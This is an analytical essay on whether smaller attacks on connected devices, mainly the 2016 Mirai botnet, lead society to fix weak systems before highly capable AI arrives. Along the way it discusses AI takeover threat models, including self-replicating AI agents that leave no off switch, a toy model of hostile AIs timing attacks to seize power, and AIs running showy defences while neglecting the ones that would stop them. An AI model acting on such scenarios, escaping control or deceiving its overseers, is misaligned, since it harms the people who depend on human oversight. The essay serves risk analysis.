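# Do smaller attacks on connected devices make society harder to attack before capable AI arrives?

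## The claim and the terms it depends on

The hardening claim is the prediction that smaller harms will lead society to fix its exploitable systems before a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could use them. These harms might be floods of junk traffic from hacked cameras, break-ins at water plants, or early accidents with AI itself. "Highly capable" here means able to find and exploit weak systems in large numbers with little or no expert help. If the claim is right, most of the easily hacked routers and cameras will have been fixed or removed before such an AI could exploit them.

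*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunt version of the claim. It argues that specialised tools would have reached anything a general-purpose AI could infect long before the AI did, so all hardware worth having is already either infected or patched. Only the patched hardware has become harder to attack, since a camera that already belongs to a criminal's network still has the flaw that let the criminal in.

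The claim matters because many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on insecure computers and equipment. The post was a reply to Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, in which an AI finds a flaw in Linux, the operating system in many small devices, and keeps the billion or so machines powerful enough to be worth running on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which players acted as senior US security officials during a massive cyberattack and learned in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The agents in that scenario control robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) discusses agents that copy themselves from one hacked computer to the next, and warns that no single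 off switch would remain once the copies had spread.

A story, an exercise and a threat model are not evidence that such an attack would work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats common vulnerabilities and dependencies between infrastructures as possible mechanisms of catastrophe, but says analysts must still establish how much they matter in a particular deployment, which seems right. Still, if incidents do lead people to remove weak devices before capable AI arrives, this kind of catastrophe would become less likely, even though nobody planned it.

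People can also harden systems on purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests tools that rapidly patch critical infrastructure in preparation for AI attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to AI that rewrites vulnerable old code to make it more secure. Such work might succeed even if the hardening claim is false, since the claim is about the effects of incidents. But someone who trusts incidents to harden systems has less reason to pay for this work.

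### Four links

The claim is a chain of four statements, and the evidence for one of them says little about the others.

1. Harmful incidents come before an AI able to exploit the same systems at scale (the incident link).
2. Those incidents lead to fixes (the repair link).
3. The fixes reach the installed base in time (the reach link). The installed base is every device in use, as distinct from those newly on sale.
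4. The fixes cover what a capable AI would use (the relevance link).

Even if no single step fails badly, most weak points can remain, because the shortfalls multiply. Suppose that incidents reveal half of the weak points a capable AI would use, that makers fix 80% of those, and that the fixes reach half of the affected devices in time. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, of the weak points would be gone.

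The incident link may not hold for every kind of system, even though botnets are common. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* suggests that infrastructure failures are rare mainly because potential attackers hold back, and calls the result a "cyberattack overhang". Its example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that, according to US agencies, placed intruders inside American infrastructure networks for possible later disruption. While intruders wait, they cause no outages for the public to react to.

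The repair link concerns hardening, which should be kept separate from the wider debate about warning shots. A warning shot is a limited harm that shows a larger danger is real and might prompt action against it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, sets out conditions for a successful one, including that the event happens early enough and that people notice it and blame AI. Its authors want restraint on AI development, so they count it as a problem when the response goes into making society more resilient. For the hardening claim, that response is a success, so a cyberattack that fails as a warning about AI could still succeed by getting a lot of old equipment replaced.

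The deadline implied by "in time" depends on the weakness. An AI needs much less skill to try a list of known passwords than to find a new flaw in an unfamiliar substation controller, so the deadline is earlier for weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Nobody can date either deadline with much confidence, but researchers can measure what share of the weak devices disappears in a year and whether that share shrinks once the easy cases are done. The devices that remain weak matter out of proportion to their number. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* observes that attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but cannot reliably patch them.

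The relevance link depends on what an AI would use a device for. If it needs somewhere to run, most household devices are useless to it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay on AI risk, points out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory just to load. It argues that a large AI would therefore have to run in data centres, and could at most take over unprotected machines for narrow jobs, as botnet operators do now. On that view, securing the right data centres would protect most of the computing power that matters, even if 99.99% of personal computers were insecure. Carl Shulman, who reviewed the essay, objected that spreading the computation over many machines is more feasible than it assumes, and that an AI might seize data-centre capacity without the owners noticing. The essay concedes that smaller models would also weaken its argument. And an old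 video recorder that could never hold a language model can still relay traffic, help to flood a target, or show what is in front of its camera. A fix that prevents one use of a device may therefore leave another possible.

### Devices, firmware and end of life

A connected device is a product with a computer and a network connection inside, such as a router, camera, recorder, TV box or controller. These products are also called the Internet of Things, or IoT. The 2017 Schneier on Security essay *Click Here to Kill Everyone* describes three parts: sensors that collect data, processors that work out a response, and actuators that change something in the world, as when a thermostat switches on the furnace. Engineers use the term cyber-physical system when software controls physical equipment in this way, as in a car or a pumping station. The attack surface of a set of systems is every point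 where an attacker could try to enter or misuse them, and it grows with each new device or feature.

Firmware is the software built into a device. A laptop owner can usually replace an unsafe program with a different one, but a camera owner generally has to wait for the maker to issue corrected firmware, which must then be installed on the camera. Some devices download and install corrections automatically. With others, the owner must find the right file, log in to a settings page and load it by hand, which few people do. Internet providers can often remotely manage the routers they supply. Some products can't be updated at all. Schneier on Security gives the example of a hackable video recorder whose owner can only throw it away and buy a new one. The same essay describes how Tesla sent a security patch to all its Model S cars overnight in September 2016, and raises the question of what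 new weaknesses the remote patching feature might introduce.

A device reaches end of life when its maker stops issuing security updates for it, even though the device still works. A camera may record for another ten years, and any firmware flaw found in that time normally remains until the owner unplugs the camera. Some makers announce the date in advance, while others stop without notice or go out of business. "Legacy device" is a broader term for anything in use that predates current security rules or practices and does not meet them. A legacy device may still get updates, and a device can reach end of life only a few years after someone buys it new.

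### How a botnet recruits and uses devices

Most devices run services, which are programs that respond when another computer contacts them. One service might provide the settings page and another the video feed. Telnet, an old protocol still present on many devices, lets a remote user type commands. A home router normally discards connection attempts from the internet, so these services stay private. A service is exposed when anyone on the public internet can reach it, either because it runs on the router itself or because the owner or the device has opened a path through the router.

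Exposure and weakness are separate properties. A company exposes its web server on purpose and may keep it well secured. Attackers can't directly reach a badly made camera behind a home router, at least until they control another machine in the house.

The crudest weakness is the default password, the login that a maker sets at the factory, often identical on every unit of a model. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* explains how the 2016 botnet Mirai used these passwords to spread. The malicious software on an infected device contacted internet addresses at random. When another device responded, the software tried logins from a fixed list of 64 well-known default combinations. If one worked, the software reported the device to a command-and-control server, the central computer from which the operator ran the network, and the new device received the same software. That device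 then began searching too, so the botnet spread faster with each device it infected.

Many infected devices under one operator's control form a botnet. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the operator names a target and all the devices send it traffic at once until it stops working. The owner of an infected camera may notice nothing. Some operators use their botnets in their own disputes, while others run "booter services" that sell attacks to paying customers.

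Attacking many connected devices takes little effort because so many of them are alike. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes experts who attributed the fast-spreading computer worms of the early 2000s to the fact that "nearly all computers have the same vulnerabilities". An attacker who can break into one unit of a popular camera can break into every unit with the same firmware and settings. The similarity also helps defenders, since one good update can protect all of those units if it reaches them.

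### Three meanings of hardening

People use "hardening" for three different improvements: safer new products, fewer weak devices in use, and better protection for the targets of attacks. The third need not involve the devices. When Mirai's floods of traffic became too much for the company that shielded the journalist Brian Krebs's website, Krebs moved the site to another protection service, Project Shield. The move improved the site's defenses but left the infected cameras as weak as before.

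An invented town shows how much the three can differ. It has 1,000 cameras that share a default password, and each can send 10 megabits of traffic per second. Someone uses them to knock a local shop's website offline with 10 gigabits per second. In response, the maker brings out a new model with a different password on every unit, and the town buys 1,500 of them over three years. Meanwhile, residents throw out 200 of the old cameras, but a discount store sells 300 more from leftover stock. The shop also pays for a filtering service that can absorb 100 gigabits per second.

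New products are now much safer, and so is the shop. The share of weak cameras has fallen from 100% to 42%, but their number has risen from 1,000 to 1,100. Together they can send 11 gigabits per second to the clinic next door, which bought no filtering. An intruder who wants to watch the street also has slightly more weak cameras to use, and the shop's filter doesn't change that. Whether the town has hardened depends on the measure, and the relevant measure for the reach link is the number of weak devices.

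### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single method covers the whole chain. The table lists the main kinds of evidence on the hardening claim. A honeypot (fourth row) is a decoy computer that records attempts to break into it.

| Evidence | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case records and laws | Who changed what after an incident, and when | Whether the change would have come anyway, and whether makers comply |
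| Firmware studies | Safeguards and known flaws in the software that makers release | How many devices in use run that software |
| Internet scans | Devices that answer from the public internet | Weak devices behind routers, and often whether an attack would succeed |
| Honeypots | Infected devices that are searching for others | Infected devices that sit idle |
| Clean-up experiments | Whether a warning or a blocked connection gets owners to act | Whether the same approach works with other owners and devices |
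| Botnet takedowns | How much of a network an operator loses, and for how long | Whether the freed devices are any safer |
| Attacks with physical effects | What intruders have managed to do to equipment | What more patient or more skilled intruders could do |
| Tests of AI systems | What an AI can break into under set conditions | How closely the test targets resemble real ones |

Counts can be somewhat unreliable even when the method is sound. Bursztein and the other researchers who studied Mirai combined honeypots with internet-wide scans, and estimated the relative size of rival networks from how often infected devices looked up the address of their command server. They identified the type of device from banners, the short texts with which a service identifies itself. They could not identify most of the devices, partly because Mirai removed those banners, and a device with several banners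 could be counted more than once.

The size of an attack is a poor measure of how many devices its operator controls, because it also depends on how fast each device can send data and how many of them the operator chose to use. If home connections become twice as fast, the same thousand cameras can send twice as much traffic, so a record attack doesn't prove that anyone has added devices.

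## Arguments that early harms will or will not lead to safer systems

The arguments on both sides come mostly from essays and comment threads, and few are mainly about cameras and routers. But each implies something about which devices people will fix and how soon. Counts of vulnerable devices can test whether smaller attacks make society harder to attack only where supporters and critics of that claim expect different counts.

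### Saturation

The LessWrong reply to Gwern's story starts from an everyday puzzle. Plenty of insecure hardware is online, so why don't more people run botnets as a hobby? The author's answer is that people with more time and skill took the easy devices long ago, and a newcomer would have to compete with a thousand other botnets for them. Applied to AI, this saturation argument, that the good hardware is already infected or patched, has three premises:

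1. Attackers compete, so one of them soon infects any device that is easy to take and worth having.
2. Specialised tools will discover each new way in before a general-purpose AI does.
3. Once attackers exploit a flaw, defenders patch it.

Commenters criticized the third premise most. Many people who find flaws sell them to brokers and government agencies instead of reporting them to the maker. The buyers keep the flaws secret because a patch would make them worthless. The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for attacks. Bruce Schneier (2017), in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, argued for disclosure because such secrets are hard to keep and critical systems become much safer once makers know what to fix. While a flaw stays secret, it causes no public incident, so nobody outside the government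 has a reason to fix it.

Attack methods also spread faster than fixes. An attacker needs only one method that works, while a camera maker has to write a fix, test it and get it onto devices that many owners no longer think about, and may decide the work isn't worth the money. In October 2016, a botnet knocked offline Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the servers of Twitter, Reddit and other sites. According to Schneier on Security, the attacker who discovered the weakness behind that botnet released the code, and within a week a dozen attack tools were using it.

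The second premise looks less plausible than it once did. Its defenders point out, probably correctly, that a model trained only to find exploits should beat a general model of the same size. But there may be no specialised model as large as the first very large general model, because the developer of a general model can spread the cost of training over many uses. In April 2026 Anthropic described a large number of previously unknown flaws that its model Claude Mythos had found, so decades of searching by people and specialised tools had evidently left many undiscovered. A LessWrong administrator responded with *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*.

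The first premise seems sound for the crudest weaknesses, such as factory passwords, but it doesn't help the hardening claim much. Suppose that of every 100 cameras, criminals have infected 60, owners have patched 35, and 5 are weak but uninfected. The saturation argument then holds for 95 of them. But an AI that can remove the criminals' malware could still take over 65 cameras, the 60 infected ones and the 5 uninfected ones.

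If saturation is real, a weak device should be infected within hours or days of going online, and a device that its owner cleans but doesn't fix should soon be infected again. Botnets should also regrow after police dismantle them, which can be checked against the record of takedowns. If a newly published flaw in a popular router sets off a wave of infections, attackers had exhausted only the methods they knew, and many of the routers were still open to infection. None of these observations would show that devices are getting safer, because that requires a rise in the share of devices that are patched.

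### Defences that improve too

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on early incidents. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker branch, an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and drones. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

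Buterin makes a similar argument about computers. In the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder will find lots of bugs. But once such tools are openly available, developers can run them on their own code before releasing it, leaving attackers nothing to find. He therefore expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to favour defence strongly, though he admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view. He bases this partly on a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. The trend comes from an AI-generated survey and assumes top-quality security practice, which makers of cheap cameras don't follow.

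Buterin makes an exception that covers most of those makers. He expects bugs to persist in components that aren't critical to security, because companies will use better tools to write more features or to cut their development budgets. He sets this exception aside because he is concerned with whether an attacker could take control of "the thing keeping us alive". But a botnet is made up of components nobody considered critical. His argument also concerns code that developers check before release, so it hardly applies to a recorder sold in 2015.

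Kokotajlo (2025), replying in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, argues mainly that nobody independent would be left to build the defences. In the AI 2027 scenario, a few AI companies absorb or crush their rivals, and the defensive tools come from the same hostile AIs that people need protection from. Those AIs could run showy defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Kokotajlo also fears that a defender six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, disagreed because building and installing physical equipment takes years, so a six-month gap matters less.

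Buterin says a successful defence needs local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, systems that it can't hack all at once, and a public that still wants to defend itself. Kokotajlo accepts that meeting these conditions could prevent a sudden, total defeat. He doubts that meeting them would win a war, because France, even with an unhackable power grid, would still face an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

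The two also differ over whether to focus on protecting potential victims, as hardening devices does, or on catching attackers. Buterin calls this the choice between armouring the sheep and hunting down the wolves. Kokotajlo would choose protection where it is possible, but notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody can live in body armour. The case for protection is stronger for connected devices than he allows, because a unique password on a camera doesn't inconvenience its owner, and police often can't reach someone who runs a botnet from another country.

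Most of this dispute is about who will control the best AI, which internet scans cannot show, but other parts are easier to check. If Buterin is right about the endgame, the time between discovering a flaw and fixing it on devices in use should shrink as tools improve, starting with critical systems. A lasting gap in repair times between well-funded software and cheap devices would fit his exception. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room to develop and install defences, so the speed of repair matters on either view.

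Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, raised a simpler objection in the same discussion. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably keeps ahead of destructive AI, nobody built one that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. One missing product is weak evidence, but the example shows that being able to build a defence is different from deciding to build it in time. The claim that smaller attacks make society harder to attack requires both.

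### Overconfident attackers

Another argument is that incompetent attackers will strike before competent ones. An AI that wants to seize power has to estimate how much preparation it needs, which is extremely hard. The AI that most underestimates the task will attack first, probably fail, and alert everyone else.

A toy model shows why the first attack could come so early. Suppose 1,000 hostile AIs start preparing on the same day, and each needs 10 years to reach an 80% chance of victory. They don't know this, so each guesses how long it needs and attacks when that time is up. The guesses follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, so they are right on average.

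The date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. If *p* is the chance that one AI guesses less than *t* years, the chance that none of the 1,000 AIs has attacked by year *t* is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals one half when *p* is about 0.0007, which on this bell curve corresponds to a guess 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, or about 3.6 years (10 − 3.2 × 2). The single most likely date is slightly later, around 3.8 years. The first attack therefore typically comes about six years too soon, even though most of the AIs are roughly right.

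The result depends on having many potential attackers. The median first attack comes in year 7 with 10 AIs but at about year 8.4 with three, and with three there is also a one-in-eight chance that none of them attacks early.

It depends even more on the AIs making separate mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may share nearly all their errors. Suppose an error common to all the AIs accounts for 90% of the variance in their guesses. The individual errors then have a standard deviation of only 0.63 years, and the typical first attack moves from year 3.6 to about year 8. If the common error also makes every AI two years too cautious, the first attack comes on time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the LessWrong user abramdemski thought that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. There would then be far fewer independent guesses than AIs.

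The model also assumes that the preparation time an AI needs doesn't fall too steeply. Suppose developers release new AIs over 50 years, during which the time needed falls from 100 years to one and the typical error in AIs' estimates of it falls from 10 years to a few weeks. The early AIs are still preparing when the last ones arrive, and the first attack comes from a late AI that has judged its chances well. If the earliest AIs need 70 years instead of 100, an overconfident early AI usually attacks first. A sudden jump in ability would be worse, since a system could go from harmless to unstoppable with no stage in between at which its attacks do damage but can be stopped.

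Some hostile AIs might wait until they were almost certain to win, but they couldn't wait forever, because a rival or a suspicious operator might stop them first. Even if most waited, a single AI that attacked at worse odds would be enough to reveal the danger. After a failed attack, the others might attack quickly before a crackdown, or learn from the mistake and hide better. The model doesn't predict which of these they would do.

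The reasoning works better for human criminals, who are numerous and make varied mistakes. Far more people want to rob a bank than to take over the world, and robbing a bank is easier, so AI-assisted crime should arrive well before an AI-assisted takeover. This supports the incident link, the first step of the hardening claim. If the link holds, there should be many clumsy attacks that gradually become more serious. A long quiet period followed by a very competent attack would be evidence against it.

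But the toy model ends on the day of the first attack. What happens next depends on how people respond, and a failed attack may not involve the weak points that a better attacker would use.

### How people read a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not expect early harms to do much to make AI systems safer. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity would not survive its first mistake with a superintelligent AI, so any disaster people do survive will come from a much weaker system. People may then draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world needs better AI for defence, and build it faster.

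Their main example is the COVID pandemic. Experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which in its riskiest form makes viruses more lethal or contagious. Whatever the origin of COVID, a pandemic that killed millions looked like an ideal time to stop the riskiest experiments, which involve few researchers and, in the authors' view, have brought negligible benefit. But in August 2025 the work was still largely unrestricted worldwide. Their example of a misdirected reaction is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised.

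September 11 is evidence that a shock can produce a fast response, but also that the response can be badly aimed. Schneier on Security notes that a US president who nominally favoured small government created the Office of Homeland Security 11 days after the attacks, and predicts that a fatal disaster involving connected devices would push the government into equally hasty regulation. The attacks also gave an opening to officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government. This suggests that a shock favours whatever plan influential people have ready, whether or not it deals with the cause.

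Engineers can make a system safer after an accident if they already understand it well enough to find the cause. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven later Apollo missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. The book also credits similarly thorough American air-crash investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. It contrasts these cases with AI companies, which can't yet explain their systems' misbehaviour in such detail.

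Botnets are more like Apollo 1 in this respect. When a camera floods a website with traffic because it has the same password as a million others, researchers can identify the cause and engineers know how to prevent it. However, while a regulator can ground a type of aircraft until airlines repair it, nobody has equivalent control over cheap cameras in people's homes. The Apollo comparison therefore gives some reason to expect better designs after an attack, but much less reason to expect repairs to devices already in use.

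Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, doubts that people will recognise a warning. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so someone who promises to worry about AI after one is only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. By definition a warning shot does no great damage, so people can always take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern compares this with the Cold War, when false alarms nearly led to nuclear attacks. People can see those false alarms as near-disasters, or as reassurance because no city was destroyed.

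Gwern disputes the idea that weak AIs will fail first and frighten everybody. He expects their failures to look amateurish, even cute, like a small child's threat to kill somebody. His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People set its threats to music and shared jokes about them, while Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Accident investigators call this pattern the normalization of deviance. People learn to live with a fault because it causes no immediate harm, until it combines with other faults and causes an accident.

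The chatbot Sydney could do very little, whereas a botnet that takes down Twitter for a day does measurable damage and is harder to dismiss. People can still get used to such attacks, though. A strong response to the first big attack, followed by a weaker response to each later one of the same size, would fit Gwern's account. Further repairs after each attack would be evidence against it.

His point about circularity also affects how to test the claim. If we count only the attacks that led to reform as warning shots, we will find that warning shots always work. A fair test has to choose incidents by their size or novelty, without looking at the aftermath, and then check what people fixed. Speeches and new committees don't count as fixes, because the repair link is about devices.

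### Systems that nobody has bothered to attack

Many systems have stayed safe so far because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. An internet-connected alarm clock may have many security flaws, but few criminals want anything from it. Their lack of interest protects the clock only until attacks become easy enough.

Whether a device model is worth attacking depends partly on how many units are in use. Suppose a criminal must spend $20,000 to develop a reliable way into one model, and then earns $1 from each device. For a camera with a million units online, the development cost is two cents per unit, so the attack is profitable. For an industrial controller with 200 units, it is $100 per unit, so the attack loses money. If AI cut the development cost to $100, the cost per controller would fall to 50 cents, and attacking it would become profitable even though its security had not changed.

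Indifference and saturation are compatible because they apply to different devices. Criminals competing for popular cameras may have left few vulnerable ones to take over, while hardly anyone has tried to attack controllers. Together, though, they create a problem for the hardening claim. Past attacks put pressure on the makers of products that criminals already found worth attacking, but cheap AI would make the other products worth attacking too, and those have had no incidents to prompt repairs.

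A device of no value to criminals may have little value to an AI either. Someone who controls a refrigerator can't do much with it, except perhaps reach other machines in the same house. But an attack can harm its victims far more than it profits the attacker. A pump controller might earn a thief nothing even though a whole town depends on it for water. An attacker who wants disruption would value the controller more than a thief would, as the Center for AI Safety's "cyberattack overhang" also implies.

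AI lowers defenders' costs as well. The owner of those 200 controllers could use the same AI to look for flaws, and might find them before any attacker does. But the owner would have to pay for the search and the repairs without a past attack to justify the expense. Any improvement would then come from deliberate hardening rather than from smaller harms.

If much of the safety of connected devices today comes from attackers' lack of interest, rarely attacked products should contain old, simple, unfixed flaws and be less secure than popular products of the same age and price. Attacks on them should rise when attack tools become cheaper, even if nobody discovers a new kind of flaw. A low number of incidents would then be poor evidence that a product is secure, and attack counts would be a misleading guide to which devices are weak.

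### Who pays for a hijacked camera

Even a large, obvious attack may not lead to repairs if the people able to make them lose nothing. Economists call harm that a transaction does to outsiders, such as pollution, an externality. In *Regulation of the Internet of Things*, Schneier (2016) applied this idea to the attack on Dyn. The owners of the hijacked cameras and recorders had bought them for their features and price, and the devices kept working during the attack. The sellers were already selling newer models. Sites such as Twitter and PayPal, which had bought none of the devices, were unreachable for most of a day. Schneier makes the same point about the attack on Brian Krebs in *We Need to Save the Internet from the Internet of Things*, noting that the cameras' owners don't know him.

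As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100,000 cameras take part in an attack that costs other people $1 million, and that proper security would have cost the maker $2 per camera. Spending $200,000 would have prevented $1 million of damage, but the maker saves that $200,000 by doing nothing and pays for none of the damage. If the next attack costs its victims $10 million, the same spending would prevent ten times as much damage, but the maker would have no more financial reason to do it.

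This result fits poorly with the hardening claim, which assumes that people respond to harm, because they respond mostly to harm that they suffer themselves. Victims of traffic floods have good reason to buy filtering for themselves but little reason to pay for repairs to strangers' cameras. One reader of Schneier's essay, who disclosed that his employer made protection equipment, argued that the only realistic answer was for likely targets to defend themselves.

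Repair should come sooner when the party that can fix a device also loses money if it stays weak. Schneier on Security explains that Microsoft, Apple and Google can pay for large security teams because their products earn so much, and that they compete partly on security. Sellers of recorders and home routers have much thinner margins. Carmakers have more to lose because cars are expensive and a hacked one can kill its driver. In 2015, Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars to fix a software flaw.

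Schneier proposes making insecurity expensive for device makers, either through minimum standards or through liability that would let a company like Dyn sue them. He expects rules in a few large markets to improve products everywhere, because most of the cost of software is in developing it and a maker has little reason to maintain a less secure version for other countries.

A reader of the essay objected that the cheapest devices come from small companies that act as fronts for anonymous manufacturers. Under pressure, a front company would fold and another would replace it, while the devices already sold would remain a danger. Another reader suggested pursuing the firms that design the underlying circuit boards and software, and requiring products to disable themselves permanently when updates stop. That requirement would take outdated devices out of use, but it would also disable cameras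 that still work. It could hardly apply to cameras people had already bought, because most of them have no way to disable themselves.

The externality argument can be overstated. Retailers may drop a brand after bad publicity, and internet providers have their own reasons to stop customers' devices from flooding their networks. A maker that wants to sell to businesses also has a reputation to protect. These pressures could lead some companies, mostly well-known ones, to fix security problems without any law requiring it.

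If externality is the main obstacle, phones and cars should improve faster than cheap cameras after comparable incidents. New cameras should improve more around the time laws take effect than around the time of attacks, and old ones should disappear mainly when they break or their owners replace them. If makers of cheap cameras quickly fixed them after the 2016 attacks, before any law required it, that would be good evidence against the argument.

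## What was fixed in the two years after the Mirai botnet

In the autumn of 2016, criminals used the Mirai botnet to knock popular websites offline with hijacked routers, cameras and video recorders. The method was so simple and the damage so public that any device maker who followed the news could have known by October what to fix. Mirai is therefore a good test of the repair link, the claim that incidents lead to fixes. Researchers also documented it unusually well. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, is the fullest account and covers the botnet from its first day in August 2016 to the end of February 2017.

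### How Mirai spread

Mirai searched at random for devices with factory passwords on ports 23 and 2323, the numbered channels that telnet usually uses. On each device that answered, it tried only 10 logins, picked at random from a list of 62, or 64 by Bursztein's count. If one worked, a separate program logged in, checked the device's processor type, and installed a matching copy of the malware.

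If only one of the 62 logins on Mirai's list worked on a device, an attacker that tried 10 of them got in about one time in six. Those odds protected hardly any devices, because thousands of infected devices were searching at once and another soon tried.

Mirai ran only in memory, so unplugging an infected camera removed it. But Krebs on Security (2016) warned on 3 October that the malware could return within minutes if the default password was still in place. Changing the password on the settings page often didn't help, because many devices had a separate password for telnet that stayed the same.

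### How researchers counted the devices

The count depends on a quirk in Mirai's code. Every connection request carries a 32-bit sequence number, which is normally random. Mirai instead used the address it was contacting, which other software would do by chance only once in about 4.3 billion requests. Antonakakis and colleagues looked for this match in data from a network telescope, which records traffic sent to a block of 4.7 million addresses. It recorded 116 billion matching requests in seven months, when chance alone would have produced about 86.

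These requests came from 55 million addresses, but providers keep reassigning addresses, so one camera can appear under many. The researchers therefore counted the devices that were searching at the start of each hour. Mirai skipped some 340 million addresses, and the telescope covered about one in 840 of the rest. A device sending five requests a second would reach the telescope roughly every three minutes, and the researchers treated a device as gone only after 20 minutes without a request. The count should therefore include even slow devices, though it would miss infected devices that had stopped searching.

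By this count, Mirai had 64,500 devices after 20 hours and between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

It was harder to tell who had made the infected devices. The researchers matched infected addresses with internet-wide scans, but could identify the device from less than a third of the banners. Most of those came from cameras, recorders and home routers, and the most common makers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. That list doesn't include Xiongmai, a Chinese company whose circuit boards go into other firms' cameras and recorders. But the security company Flashpoint traced one of the logins Mirai used to Xiongmai's parts, and SEC Consult's *Millions Of Xiongmai Video Surveillance Devices Can Be Hacked Via Cloud Feature* puts the number of infected Xiongmai devices in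 the hundreds of thousands. The list and these reports could both be right, since so many devices remained unidentified and devices with Xiongmai parts carry other companies' names. As a result, nobody can say with much confidence which maker's fix would have helped most.

Researchers extracted passwords and the addresses of command servers from 1,028 samples of Mirai collected from honeypots and malware archives. The internet company Akamai ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded orders for 15,194 separate attacks in five months.

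### The attacks

The largest attack on Brian Krebs's site, on 21 September 2016, reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. Akamai logged about 12,800 addresses during an attack that day, and 96% of them had also been scanning for new victims in a way distinctive to Mirai, which leaves little doubt that Mirai was the source. OVH, a large European hosting company, reported a bigger attack the same month, in which 145,000 devices sent about 1,000 gigabits per second. OVH didn't take part in the study, so these figures come only from the company.

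The match was weaker for the attack on Dyn on 21 October, at 71%, so other devices may have joined in. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the same operator was also attacking PlayStation and Xbox servers, and concluded that he was probably targeting gaming. The loss of Twitter and Reddit for much of a day seems to have been a side effect. Another operator attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, and later confessed that a competitor had paid him $10,000 to do it. Both operators had small aims, which fits the incident link's prediction that early attackers will be clumsy.

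On 26 November that operator's version of Mirai began to spread through port 7547, which providers often use to manage customers' routers. It exploited a flaw, published earlier that month, in how one router handled the port. According to Deutsche Telekom's *The "open interface" myth*, the German provider's routers didn't have the flaw, but attempts to exploit it made some models malfunction. About 900,000 customers lost some or all of their service. Bursztein describes the routers as compromised, but G DATA (2016) cites outside researchers who also concluded that repeated requests had crashed them.

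Telecompaper's *Global cyberattack caused Telekom Deutschland router outage* quotes Telekom's head of IT security as saying that the attempt to load malware might have gone unnoticed if the routers hadn't crashed. A more careful attacker would have given Telekom much less reason to hurry.

### Who fixed what

| Response | Date | Reach | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs's site gets new protection | By 25 September 2016 | One website | A victim's defences |
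| Makers drop shared passwords | Some before October 2016, others by 2018 | New models | New products |
| Xiongmai promises a recall | 24 October 2016 | Apparently no devices | Nothing |
| Providers block telnet | By mid-November 2016 | Unknown, possibly millions of devices | Exposure of devices in use |
| Deutsche Telekom filters traffic and updates routers | From 28 November 2016 | Router models behind an outage for 900,000 customers | Devices in use |
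| Police arrest Mirai operators | From February 2017 | A few people | No devices |
| BrickerBot disables weak devices | By June 2017 | Large but uncounted | Devices in use |

Deutsche Telekom's repair is the best evidence here for the hardening claim. The company told customers that it first filtered its network so that attackers could no longer reach port 7547. It then sent out new firmware, starting two days after the attack began, and most customers only had to restart their routers. Telekom could do this because it had a working channel to each router, and it had a strong motive because the people offline were its paying customers. This fits the externality argument, under which fixes should come quickly when whoever can make them also bears the loss.

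Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that Telekom's patch best explains why Mirai shrank after its November peak. That is doubtful if Telekom's routers never joined the botnet. Patching at Eircom in Ireland and TalkTalk in Britain is a better explanation. Both networks were among the most infected in late November and had dropped back by 10 December, which the researchers also attribute to prompt patching.

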